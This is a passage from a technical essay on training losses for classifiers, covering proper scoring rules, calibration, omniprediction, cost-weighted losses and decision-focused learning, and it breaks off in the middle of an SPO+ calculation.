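The expected log loss is -η ln q - (1 - η) ln(1 - q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q - η)/(q(1 - q)), which is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore has its only minimum at q = η, so log loss is strictly proper too.

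Some plausible losses fail this test. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between q and the outcome, and η is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 then gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Buja and colleagues note that this loss underlies support vector machines. The error count is proper but not strictly proper, because every q on the same side of one half as η gives the same expected loss.

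The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier was at the US Weather Bureau when he proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). By then, meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts without agreeing on a scale of goodness. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. They write that scoring rules are meant to measure the quality of forecasts and to encourage forecasters "to make careful assessments and to be honest". Brier and Good proposed their scores decades before machine learning adopted them, whereas Cortes and Vapnik arrived at hinge loss by giving up the objective they wanted for one they could minimize.

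Gneiting and Raftery also give a rigorous version of a 1971 result by Savage that characterizes all proper scoring rules. They work with rewards, but the result also holds for losses with the signs reversed. Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss when the true probability is η. For the Brier score, H(η) = η(1 - η), whose graph is an arch. A forecaster who reports q in effect chooses the tangent to the arch at q. The tangent's height at 1 is the loss if the patient is sick, its height at 0 is the loss if healthy, and its height at η is the expected loss.

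A report of 0.4 gives a line with height 0.24 at 0.4 and slope 0.2. If the true probability is 0.1, the expected loss is the line's height there, 0.18, twice the minimum of 0.09. A line that touches an arch never passes below it, so no report has a lower expected loss than the true probability. The same construction works for any concave H (one whose graph never bends upward), and every proper scoring rule arises this way, apart from some technical exceptions. Infinitely many losses therefore reward honest probabilities, so wanting honest probabilities is not enough to justify choosing cross-entropy over the others.

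### Baum and Wilczek's proposal for neural networks

In the 1980s, researchers usually trained neural networks to minimize the squared difference between outputs and targets. Baum and Wilczek (1988), in *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks*, proposed treating the outputs as probabilities and maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded outcomes. If f is the network's output for a disease and t is 1 when the patient has it and 0 otherwise, each case contributes

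t ln f + (1 - t) ln(1 - f),

which is minus the log loss.

Baum and Wilczek's main example is medical diagnosis. The input lists a patient's symptoms, and each output stands for one illness. They find it natural to read the outputs as probabilities whenever a network has to generalize from limited and noisy examples. Their formula also allows the target t to lie between 0 and 1 for patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. They say that a good diagnostic system should suggest laboratory tests in doubtful cases, and that the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the inputs would show which tests matter most.

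Baum and Wilczek also wanted to make training more efficient. Suppose a healthy patient gets an output of 0.01. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the output is only 0.02, so the network learns very little from this patient. The derivative of the log loss is about 1.01, so learning continues. They wrote that networks trained on squared error could not reach outputs of exactly 0 or 1, and that researchers had been replacing those targets with ad hoc values such as 0.2 and 0.8.

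Wanting probabilities can't fully explain why Baum and Wilczek preferred log-likelihood to squared error, because both losses are strictly proper. A network that could represent any function and fully minimized either loss would output the same probabilities. Baum and Wilczek wanted the outputs to give definite information about patients, but they also expected log-likelihood to work better. Their proposal supports the second view as a partial account of what cross-entropy was for.

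### One set of probabilities, several costs

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients. In the low-risk group 10% are ill and in the high-risk group 40% are, but the hospital can't tell which patients within a group are ill. Flagging nobody gives the fewest errors, 50 missed cases. Flagging the high-risk group would avoid 40 of those misses but cause 60 false alarms.

If a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost for a patient with probability p of being ill is 4p without a flag and 1 - p with one. Flagging has the lower expected cost when p is above 0.2, so the hospital should flag the high-risk group, which reduces the total cost from 200 with nobody flagged to 100. In general, if a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 - c, flagging is worthwhile when p is above c, the cost threshold. Costs of 1 and 4 correspond to c = 0.2.

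A second hospital might use the same model to screen for a more dangerous disease, where a miss costs 20. Its threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05, and it should flag everybody.

| Patients flagged | Misses | False alarms | Errors | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| High-risk group | 10 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 260 |
| Everybody | 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

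Both hospitals can use a model that outputs probabilities of 10% and 40% without retraining it, and so can a researcher who only counts errors. A model that minimizes expected hinge loss gives every patient in both groups a score of -1. That score shows only that illness is less likely than not, so neither hospital can use it to find the policy it needs.

In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argues from cases like this that classification is a premature decision that "usurps the decision maker" by fixing the costs of mistakes in advance. He wants a weather service to give him the probability of rain, rather than tell him that it will rain, so that he can decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella.

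Physicians often reply that they need a yes or a no because they must eventually choose between two actions. Harrell answers that a third option, such as ordering another test, is often best when the probability is in the middle, and that many treatments are reversible. If a binary choice is unavoidable, he thinks it should be made at the point of care, where people know how bad each kind of mistake would be, and not in the data analysis. A probability also gives the chance that a decision is wrong. If a physician leaves a patient with a 10% risk untreated, there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake.

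Harrell accepts classifiers for tasks such as reading printed letters, where there is one right answer and a repeated trial would nearly always give the same result. His argument applies to outcomes, including many medical ones, that differ between people who have the same model inputs.

Harrell also argues, in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), that accuracy can lead researchers to the wrong model. He simulated 400 people whose risk depended strongly on age and sex, and fitted models with and without each variable. A likelihood test correctly indicated that both variables mattered, yet the model that used age alone classified more people correctly than the model that used both. A model that used neither variable and predicted the event for everyone was right 57.3% of the time, only slightly less often than the model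 that used sex alone.

The simulation is evidence that accuracy can misrank models in small samples, not that it is the wrong goal. Over a whole population, no model is more accurate than the Bayes classifier, which predicts whichever class is more likely under the true probabilities. In a sample of 400, a few people whose probabilities are near one half can reverse the ranking, because accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff each forecast falls.

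### The costs inside a scoring rule

Each proper scoring rule is provably a weighted sum of the losses of users with different costs. This complicates the second view's claim that costs can be kept out of training.

Consider a user with cost threshold c who acts whenever the stated probability q is above c. This user loses 1 - c if the patient is sick and q is at or below c, loses c if the patient is healthy and q is above c, and otherwise loses nothing. Call this loss L_c(q). Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Savage in 1971 and Schervish in 1989 showed, with increasing generality, that essentially every proper scoring rule has the form

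L(q) = ∫ L_c(q) ω(c) dc,

where the integral runs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and ω(c) is a weight that is never negative.

For smooth losses, Buja and colleagues give a short derivation. Write s(q) for the loss on a sick patient and h(q) for the loss on a healthy one. If the loss is proper, the slope of the expected loss must be zero at q = η, so

η s′(η) + (1 - η) h′(η) = 0.

This holds for every η, so -s′(q)/(1 - q) and h′(q)/q are the same function of q, which is the weight ω(q). As q rises past a threshold c, the users with that threshold begin to act. This raises each user's loss by c if the patient is healthy and lowers it by 1 - c if the patient is sick. Adding up these changes gives the integral.

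Log loss, for example, gives a user with threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 - c)). If the model assigns probability q to a patient being sick, and the patient is sick, every user with a threshold above q misses the case and loses 1 - c. Multiplying that loss by the weight gives 1/c, and integrating 1/c from q to 1 gives the total, -ln q.

The Brier score has the same weight at every threshold, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives that weight as 2. Buja and colleagues also converted boosting's exponential loss into a loss on probabilities, using q = 1/(1 + e^(-2f)) for a score f, and found that its weight at threshold c is proportional to 1/(c(1 - c))^(3/2). The table shows each weight relative to its value at c = 0.5.

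| Loss | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss | 25 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Boosting loss | 127 | 12 | 2.0 | 1 |

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) includes a table of weight functions in which the error count has all its weight at c = 0.5. Counting errors therefore suits only users for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

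For the two patient groups, a model that states 10% and 40% has a total Brier score of 33, and a model that states 25% for everyone has 37.5. Under either model, users with thresholds below 10% flag everybody and users with thresholds above 40% flag nobody, so the whole difference of 4.5 comes from users with thresholds between 10% and 40%.

Cross-entropy, or log loss, also has a distribution of costs built into it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that log loss spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the cost threshold, so every tenfold range of cost ratios gets the same weight. Users for whom a miss is 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm count as much, as a group, as users for whom it is 1 to 10 times as bad. These weights assume that each user's two costs add up to 1. A different convention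 would change the weights, but the loss would still imply some balance among users. Few people who train a network with cross-entropy choose it because they want this balance.

### When the hidden weights matter

The weights matter when a model's probabilities are wrong. The true probabilities are 10% for the low-risk group and 40% for the high-risk group. Suppose Model A predicts 1% and 40%, while Model B predicts 10% and 60%, so each is wrong about one group. The table compares both with a model that predicts the true values, and gives totals for all 200 patients.

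| | Model A (1%, 40%) | Model B (10%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier score | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Excess log loss | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Extra errors for a user who counts errors | 0 | 20 |
| Extra cost if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm | 100 | 0 |

The Brier score ranks Model A first and log loss ranks Model B first. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the two rules weight users differently. Model A's error harms users with low thresholds, who should flag the low-risk group but don't. Log loss gives those users more weight than the Brier score does, so choosing between the rules means deciding how much those users should count relative to others.

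Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts are rarely ideal, so their ranking may depend on the scoring rule. They suggest plotting each model's average loss at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, as they do for Models A and B, somebody has to decide which users matter more.

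In 2017, Assel and colleagues raised a version of this objection in medicine, criticizing the Brier score for averaging over cost ratios that no clinician would find plausible. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a stated range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This makes the value judgment explicit but does not remove it. Concentrating the weight near a single threshold goes further and leads to the third view.

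Defenders of the second view can reply that the weights stop mattering once a model reaches the true probabilities. Every strictly proper scoring rule has its minimum at the true probabilities, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough data would output 10% and 40% under any of them, which would serve every user well. Buja and colleagues expect special weights to help flexible models less than models that can't fit the true probabilities, such as linear ones. A later section covers experiments that test this by training large networks with different scoring rules.

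*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) bounds how much users can lose by relying on imperfect probabilities. For any proper loss with values between 0 and 1, using a model's probabilities instead of the true ones raises the expected loss by at most twice the average error in the probabilities. If the probabilities are off by 1 percentage point on average, each user's expected loss rises by at most 0.02 per case. The bound doesn't cover log loss, which has no upper limit.

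The true probabilities can be extremely hard to learn. Gibbs and Tibshirani cite a classic result for the case where nothing is known about the probabilities except that they change at a limited rate. With k features and n examples, the average error in the worst case shrinks no faster than n^(-1/(k+2)). With ten features, halving the error would then take about 4,000 times as much data. Real problems may be easier, but in general a model can approach the ideal described in the reply without reaching it.

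### Why a good score may not be enough

When a model's probabilities don't match the true ones, a good score under one scoring rule doesn't ensure that every user benefits. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which half of 100 events occur. A forecaster states either 0% or 100% each time, and is right for 80% of the events that occur and 80% of those that don't. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time.

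Suppose someone must bet on each event. A bet that it will occur wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't occur wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Betting that it will occur is better whenever its probability is above 10%. Given a constant forecast of 50%, this person always bets that the event will occur and wins 40 in total. Someone who follows the forecaster with the better Brier score wins only 30, because that forecaster gives a probability of 0% to 10 events that occur. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper scoring rule, a forecaster can do no worse than the constant forecast under that rule and still cause a substantial loss under another.

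The forecaster's problem is poor calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. (Classification calibration, from the first view, is a different property, of losses rather than forecasts.) If the forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead of 0% and 100%, the bettor would have made the best bet each time, given the information in the forecasts, and won 40.

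Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration protects every user in this setting. They compare a user who follows the forecasts with one who knows only the overall frequency of the event. If gains and losses are at most 1 per event, the first user's total payoff can fall below the second's by at most four times the total calibration error. The bound holds because every user's decision problem amounts to a proper scoring rule, where the loss is the user's own loss after acting on the forecast.

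However, minimizing log loss doesn't always produce calibrated forecasts. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single feature x, which is spread evenly between -3 and 1 in the healthy class and between -1 and 3 in the sick class. The two classes are equally common, so the true probability of illness is 0 below -1, one half from -1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression, which minimizes log loss, can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%. Predicting 50% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

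Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model's forecasts are close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. A deep network could make such an adjustment itself with a few more layers, so a well-trained one has probably made it already. They offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many recent networks are well calibrated. Earlier image classifiers often were not, perhaps because they fitted small training sets so closely that a low training loss no longer meant a low loss on new images.

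Developers can also recalibrate a finished model. Pool Adjacent Violators, an algorithm from the 1950s, sorts cases by their stated probability, merges neighboring groups whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order, and replaces each probability with its group's observed frequency. The result has the lowest squared error of any adjustment that preserves the order of the stated probabilities, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that the same adjustment has guarantees for a much broader class of losses.

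### One predictor for many losses

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every patient the overall frequency satisfies it. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) go further by seeking to train one predictor without specifying a loss, which is introduced only when somebody has to act. Their motivation is medical. The same estimate of infection risk might inform both whether a person may take a walk and whether that person may work in a nursing home, and future treatments may carry unforeseeable costs.

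An omnipredictor is defined relative to a family of losses and a family of competing models. For every loss in the family of losses, a user can convert the predictor's outputs into actions whose expected loss is almost as low as that of the best competing model, even if that model was chosen for that loss. The user essentially takes the actions that would be right if the outputs were true probabilities. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) emphasizes that the predictor learns from the data once and needs no further learning for a new loss.

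Ordinary training often can't provide this. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which a case has two features, x₁ and x₂, both greater than zero, and its probability of being positive is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). A user with cost threshold c should act when (1 - c)x₁ is greater than c·x₂. The boundary is the line x₁ = x₂ when c = 0.5 and the line 4x₁ = x₂ when c = 0.2. These lines have different slopes, but a linear classifier's boundaries are parallel at all cutoffs, so recalibrating a linear classifier trained for one user can't produce the right boundary for the other.

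The solution is multicalibration, an idea from research on fairness between groups. The algorithm divides the inputs into cells and uses the observed frequency of the outcome in each cell as the predicted probability. It keeps refining the cells until no competing model's output is noticeably correlated with the outcome within any cell.

Why this helps is easiest to see when the correlation is exactly zero. Within a cell, a competitor's average output is then the same for sick and healthy patients. If the loss is convex in the output, replacing the competitor's varying outputs with their average can't increase the expected loss. The competitor therefore does no better in that cell than a single fixed action, and a user who knows how often patients in the cell are sick can choose the best fixed action. Adding up the losses across cells gives the guarantee.

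The argument needs convex losses, and Gopalan and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail for others. It can also fail when the competitors are classifiers that apply a cutoff to a model's output. This matters for users choosing between two actions, because their losses jump at a threshold.

Later work by Gibbs and Tibshirani covers those users too. It considers every bounded proper loss, and so every user with a single cost threshold and bounded costs. Their method uses the mixture representation to reduce this family to a small collection of cost-weighted error counts. If the competitors have finite VC dimension d, the shortfall against the best competitor after n examples shrinks as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. This is also the best possible rate for the error count alone, so serving all these users takes little more data than serving one. They also prove that methods based on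 multicalibration need more data. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the aim to many tasks as well as many losses.

These guarantees assume that the cases come independently from one stable population. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) studies a harder setting, in which cases arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern, even one chosen to defeat the forecaster. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best competitor. No forecaster can guarantee that its average regret per case will shrink to zero for all bounded proper losses at once. Even with only two competitors, any forecaster will have an expected regret of at least T/12 on some sequence of T cases, under some proper loss with values between 0 and 1.

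The proof relies on users with sharp thresholds. After the outcomes are known, one can always find a threshold at which one of the two competitors made no mistakes and the forecaster made many. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that when the only competitor is a constant forecast, a forecaster can keep regret from growing faster than √T for all bounded proper losses at once. The obstacle appears when competitors can use information about each case.

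Low regret is easier to achieve on smoother losses. Liu and colleagues prove that a single forecaster can keep its regret to roughly the cube root of T on every mixable proper loss, a class that includes log loss and the Brier score, and that no forecaster can do substantially better for the class as a whole. The same forecaster can also keep its regret on the ordinary error count to about √T, because that loss has a threshold fixed in advance. In this setting, a forecaster can leave costs to the users if their losses are smooth or their thresholds are known in advance, but it can't guarantee low regret for every threshold that someone might choose later.

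## Third view: the loss should carry the real costs of mistakes

On the third view, developers should build the harm done by each kind of mistake into the training loss. Training favors behavior that lowers the loss, so if a missed pneumonia does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the loss should penalize it four times as heavily. Developers who leave harm out are still weighting the mistakes, because a classifier trained only to minimize errors treats them all as equally harmful.

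### Russell's standard model and the Google Photos labels

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broad version of this argument. In *If We Succeed* (2022) he describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and build a machine to optimize it. He sees the same pattern outside AI, including among statisticians, who "minimize an expected loss function". A network trained to minimize cross-entropy fits this description. Russell thinks the standard model will become untenable in real applications, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly.

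In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) separates networks that only perceive from networks whose outputs are actions. He considers accuracy an unproblematic goal for the first kind, since even a safe superintelligent machine would need accurate and well-calibrated perception. Such a network might output a 70% probability that a dog is a Norfolk terrier and a 30% probability that it is a Norwich terrier, and the rest of the system would then decide what to do. Accuracy becomes a problematic goal when the network's output is posted directly as a label on someone's photograph, because that action has consequences.

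Russell's example is from 2015, when Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, complained on Twitter that Google Photos had labeled him and a friend as gorillas. Russell writes that it is unclear exactly how the error occurred, but he calls it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimized a fixed loss that penalized all errors equally. Such a loss penalizes confusing two breeds of terrier as much as labeling a person a gorilla. This is Russell's inference, not Google's account of its training.

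The inference is plausible, because ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct label. If a network gives "person" a probability of 60%, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% goes to "gorilla" or to "dancer". But equal penalties can't fully explain the mistake. A loss that penalizes all errors equally still penalizes this one, so a network that had learned to recognize the two people would have avoided it. Something else, such as the choice of training photographs, must explain why the network failed on them. The equal penalties explain why training put no extra weight on avoiding a label that could do so much harm.

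The system could also have taken that care after training. Suppose that wrongly posting "gorilla" on a picture of a person has a cost of 1,000 and leaving a picture unlabeled has a cost of 1. If the network gives "gorilla" a probability of 90% and "person" 10%, posting the label has an expected cost of 100, so the system should post nothing. It can make that decision without a new training loss, as long as the probabilities are reasonable. If the network is badly overconfident and gives "person" only 0.01%, the expected cost of posting drops to 0.1, and the system will post the label under the same rule.

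Russell does not propose a better list of penalties as the remedy. A system with 5,000 labels has about 25 million ways to mistake one for another, and he writes that Google would have found it very difficult to specify all the penalties in advance. One shortcut is to base the penalties on how similar the categories are. *A hierarchical loss and its problems when classifying non-hierarchically* (2017) defines a measure that can penalize confusing a sheepdog with a skyscraper more than confusing it with a poodle. But a hierarchy based on biology would put humans and gorillas close together, so the Google Photos error would receive one of the smaller penalties.

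Russell wants the algorithm to treat the costs as uncertain. It might then ask a designer whether misclassifying a person as an animal is worse than misclassifying a dog as a cat, and leave some images unlabeled. He notes that by early 2018 Google Photos reportedly would not label gorillas, even in a very clear picture.

Quanta Magazine illustrates the general idea with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. The robot estimates that the booking is worth between -40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so a robot that maximized the average would book the room. If every value in the range is equally likely, asking her first is worth 18 on average, because she accepts 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does. The robot has a reason to ask only because it doesn't know what she wants.

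### Putting costs into hinge loss and log loss

With two classes and known costs, the usual method is to multiply each patient's loss by the cost of misclassifying that patient. If a miss costs 4 and a false alarm costs 1, the loss on each sick patient is multiplied by 4. Adding three extra copies of each sick patient's record to the training set has the same effect.

With log loss, the expected weighted loss for a patient whose true probability of illness is η becomes

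-4η ln q - (1 - η) ln(1 - q).

The expected loss is lowest at q = 4η/(1 + 3η), which is above one half exactly when η is above 0.2. That is the right cost threshold, so the hospital can keep the ordinary cutoff of one half. But q is no longer the probability of illness. For patients with a true probability of 10% the best output is 31%, and for those with 40% it is 73%. In both cases the odds are four times too high, so anyone who knows the weight can divide by four to recover the true odds.

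A model flexible enough to fit the true probabilities therefore gains nothing from the weights. It flags the same patients whether the developer trains it with weighted log loss and a cutoff of 0.5 or with ordinary log loss and a cutoff of 0.2.

The weights matter more for hinge loss, because without them the score with the lowest expected loss is the same for patients at 10% and at 40%. With the weight of 4, that score is +1 for every patient above 20% and -1 for every patient below, which is the correct split. A hospital with a different cost ratio would have to retrain the model.

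It matters where in the formula the cost goes. A developer might try to make misses expensive by demanding a larger margin from sick patients, with a loss of max(0, 4 - a) for a sick patient with score a and the usual max(0, 1 + a) for a healthy one. At a score of zero this charges 4 for the sick patient and 1 for the healthy one, just as the weighted hinge loss does. Yet for patients with a 40% chance of illness, the expected loss is

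0.4(4 - a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 2.2 + 0.2a

for scores between -1 and 4, so the best score is -1 and nobody flags them. The weighted hinge loss gives 2.2 - a for scores between -1 and 1, so the best score is +1. Moving the margin changed the height of the loss at zero but not its slope, and the slope decides which way the score goes. For a convex loss that is smooth at zero, the slopes for the two classes must be in the same ratio as the costs.

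In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, Scott (2010) extends the bounds of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe from the error count to costs that depend on the true label. He shows that useful bounds exist exactly when the surrogate satisfies a calibration condition for those costs. He also identifies which losses with uneven margins satisfy this condition, and treats the hinge, squared, exponential and sigmoid versions in detail. A surrogate can therefore stand in for a cost-weighted error count just as it can for a plain one, but the third view still needs the first view's theory to justify this.

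Developers can use the same approach with more than two classes. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, propose measuring a classifier by its real-world cost, such as its financial impact, and training it with a cross-entropy weighted by those costs. They argue that users can interpret such a measure more directly than accuracy. Both the measure and the loss require someone to supply the costs.

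### Concentrating a scoring rule near one threshold

Weighting patients by class moves the threshold, but the weighted log loss still penalizes inaccurate probabilities for every patient. A simple model can't get them all right, and may fit patients far from the threshold better than those near it, for whom a small error can change the decision. In 2003 Hand and Vinciotti proposed a remedy for logistic regression, which software often fits by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. At each step, they gave more weight to cases whose current estimated probability was close to the threshold.

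Buja and colleagues show that this procedure minimizes a proper scoring rule. Since every such rule is a weighted mixture of the losses of users with different thresholds, Hand and Vinciotti had in effect moved most of the weight to one group of users. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring. They do it with the weight function

ω(q) = q^(α - 1)(1 - q)^(β - 1),

whose two parameters set where the weight lies. Setting both to 0 gives log loss and setting both to 1 gives the Brier score. For positive values the weight is centered on α/(α + β), and it becomes narrower as α and β grow. With α = 6 and β = 14, for instance, it is centered on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the limit, only users with a threshold of exactly 0.3 count, and the loss becomes their cost-weighted error count.

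They test the method on an artificial example designed by Hand and Vinciotti, with 4,000 points spread evenly over a square. The probability of the positive class at each point is the point's angle from the horizontal axis, measured at one corner, divided by 90 degrees, so it rises from 0 on the horizontal side to 1 on the vertical side. The boundary is a straight line at 45 degrees for a threshold of 0.5 and at 27 degrees for a threshold of 0.3.

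A linear model can represent either line but not both, because its boundaries are parallel. Ordinary logistic regression fits a compromise, with a 0.3 boundary that is roughly parallel to the 45-degree line and misclassifies many points. A linear model tailored to 0.3 comes close to the true 0.3 boundary, but its 0.5 boundary then runs in the wrong direction.

Buja and colleagues express the gain from tailoring the loss to each user as an inequality. For any mixture of users, the lowest total loss a single model can achieve is at least as high as the total when each user gets a separate model fitted to that user's own threshold. The two totals are equal if one model can fit the true probabilities, which is why tailoring should help linear models more than flexible ones. Buja and colleagues suggest that boosting, which builds very flexible models, succeeds in spite of its loss function. Decision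 trees are a partial exception, because a rule weighted toward extreme probabilities can produce trees that are unusually easy to interpret.

The evidence from real data is modest. Buja and colleagues used medical records from 724 Pima Indians, some of whom had diabetes, and split them at random into training and test sets 400 times. On half of the splits they fitted ordinary logistic regression, and on the other half a linear model tailored to a threshold of 0.9. They then compared the cost-weighted errors on the test sets:

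| Threshold used to score the models | Result for the tailored model |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Clearly better |
| 0.90 | Better, at the border of statistical significance |
| 0.50 | Slightly worse |

The clearest gain came at a different threshold from the one the model was tailored for. All 400 splits reuse the same 724 people, so the significance tests are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on other data. A threshold of 0.9 also means that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, whereas in disease screening a miss is usually worse. Still, the results go in the direction the theory predicts, including the small loss at 0.5.

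Tailoring also makes the optimization harder. With the usual S-shaped conversion from scores to probabilities, Buja and colleagues prove that the losses in their family are convex only if α and β both lie between -1 and 0. Log loss and boosting loss meet this condition, but tailoring normally requires positive values. They argue that the fits can remain stable if the model's probabilities are closer to the threshold than the true ones are, and that shrinking the coefficients helps achieve this. The loss still becomes more like the error count that Cortes and Vapnik had to abandon as it gets closer to one user's actual costs.

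### Training for the decision instead of the prediction

Many decisions are more complicated than whether to flag a patient. A delivery company predicts the travel time on every road and then computes the fastest route. It would normally train the predictor with squared error, which doesn't take the route into account. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposes training it on the quality of the route instead, an approach known as decision-focused learning.

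Their loss, called the SPO loss after the paper's title, is the actual cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision. In symbols, if c is the list of true costs, ĉ the prediction and w*(ĉ) the decision that looks best under the prediction, the loss is

c · w*(ĉ) - c · w*(c).

Suppose two roads lead to a customer, and today the first takes 10 minutes and the second takes 12. A model that predicts 11.5 and 11 minutes is close on both, but it sends the driver down the second road and wastes 2 minutes. A model that predicts 20 and 40 minutes is far off on both but picks the faster road. The first model has a much lower squared error, but the second has a lower SPO loss.

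Elmachtoub and Grigas give a similar example with 20 days of data. The travel time on each of two roads is a curved function of one feature, but the model can fit only a straight line to each. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road for a range of values. The lines that minimize the SPO loss look nothing like the data, but a driver who uses them takes the right road every time. Many pairs of lines do equally well, as long as they cross when the feature is between 0.8 and 0.9. Those lines would be useless to a customer who wanted to know when the driver would arrive. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest adding some squared error to the loss to keep the predictions sensible.

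The SPO loss matches the company's goal almost exactly, but it is hard to minimize. Changing a predicted time by a few seconds usually leaves the route the same, so the loss stays flat until the route changes, then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the zero-one loss is a special case of the SPO loss, in which the decision is a number between -1/2 and 1/2 and the cost is the label. Minimizing the SPO loss is therefore at least as hard as minimizing the number of errors.

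Ties cause another problem. If a model predicts a cost of zero for every route, all routes tie, and the loss would be zero if it assumed that the driver picks the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas prevent this by assuming that the driver picks the worst of the tied routes.

They replace the SPO loss with a convex upper bound, SPO+. For the two roads it has a simple form. Let d be the predicted advantage of the first road, meaning the predicted time on the second minus the predicted time on the first. When the first road is actually 2 minutes faster, the SPO+ loss is

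max(0, 2 - 2d).

This is a hinge that reaches zero only when the predicted advantage is at least 1 minute, half the true advantage, so that threshold acts as a margin.

| Predicted times (true times: 10 and 12) | Squared error | Road chosen | SPO loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 11 | 3.25 | Second | 2 | 3 |
| 11 and 11.5 | 1.25 | First | 0 | 1 |
| 20 and 40 | 884 | First | 0 | 0 |

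If the first road were 10 minutes faster, the loss would be max(0, 10 - 2d), so getting the order wrong that day would produce a larger loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ is the hinge loss when the SPO loss is the zero-one loss. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses SPO+ as a surrogate because the original loss is generally not convex. Under the third view, then, training still uses a surrogate even when the user's costs are fully known.

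### When squared error leads to better decisions

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ over ordinary training generally grew as the model became less able to represent the true relationship. When that relationship was highly nonlinear, a linear model trained with SPO+ even beat random forests, which are much more flexible. As with tailored scoring rules, a model that must be wrong somewhere does better if the loss steers its errors to places where they don't affect the decision.

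If the model can represent the truth, least squares can do better than the SPO loss. Suppose the difference in travel time between two roads is a linear function of one feature plus random noise. Least squares uses every day's data to estimate the feature value at which the roads are equally fast. The SPO loss uses much less of the data, because moving that estimate slightly changes the decision only on days when the feature falls between the old and new positions, so only those days help to choose between them.

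By a rough calculation, misplacing the crossing point by h adds about h² to the average travel time, because few days are affected and the two roads take nearly the same time on those days. With n days of data, noise in the average SPO loss hides differences of about √(h/n). These differences are as large as the extra travel time when h is about n^(-1/3), so the extra time under the SPO loss shrinks like n^(-2/3). For least squares, h is about n^(-1/2), and the extra time shrinks like 1/n. With eight times as much data, the extra time falls to one eighth under least squares and to one quarter under the SPO loss.

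The surrogate has a different weakness. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ over the whole population also minimizes the SPO loss if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean. Travel times often aren't symmetric, because accidents cause rare, long delays. Suppose the first road is 1 minute faster than the second on four days out of five and 9 minutes slower on the fifth, and nothing in the data predicts when the slow days will come. On average the first road is 1 minute slower, so the driver should always take the second.

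Least squares predicts the average difference and gets this right. The expected SPO+ loss is

0.8 max(0, 1 - 2d) + 0.2 max(0, 9 + 2d),

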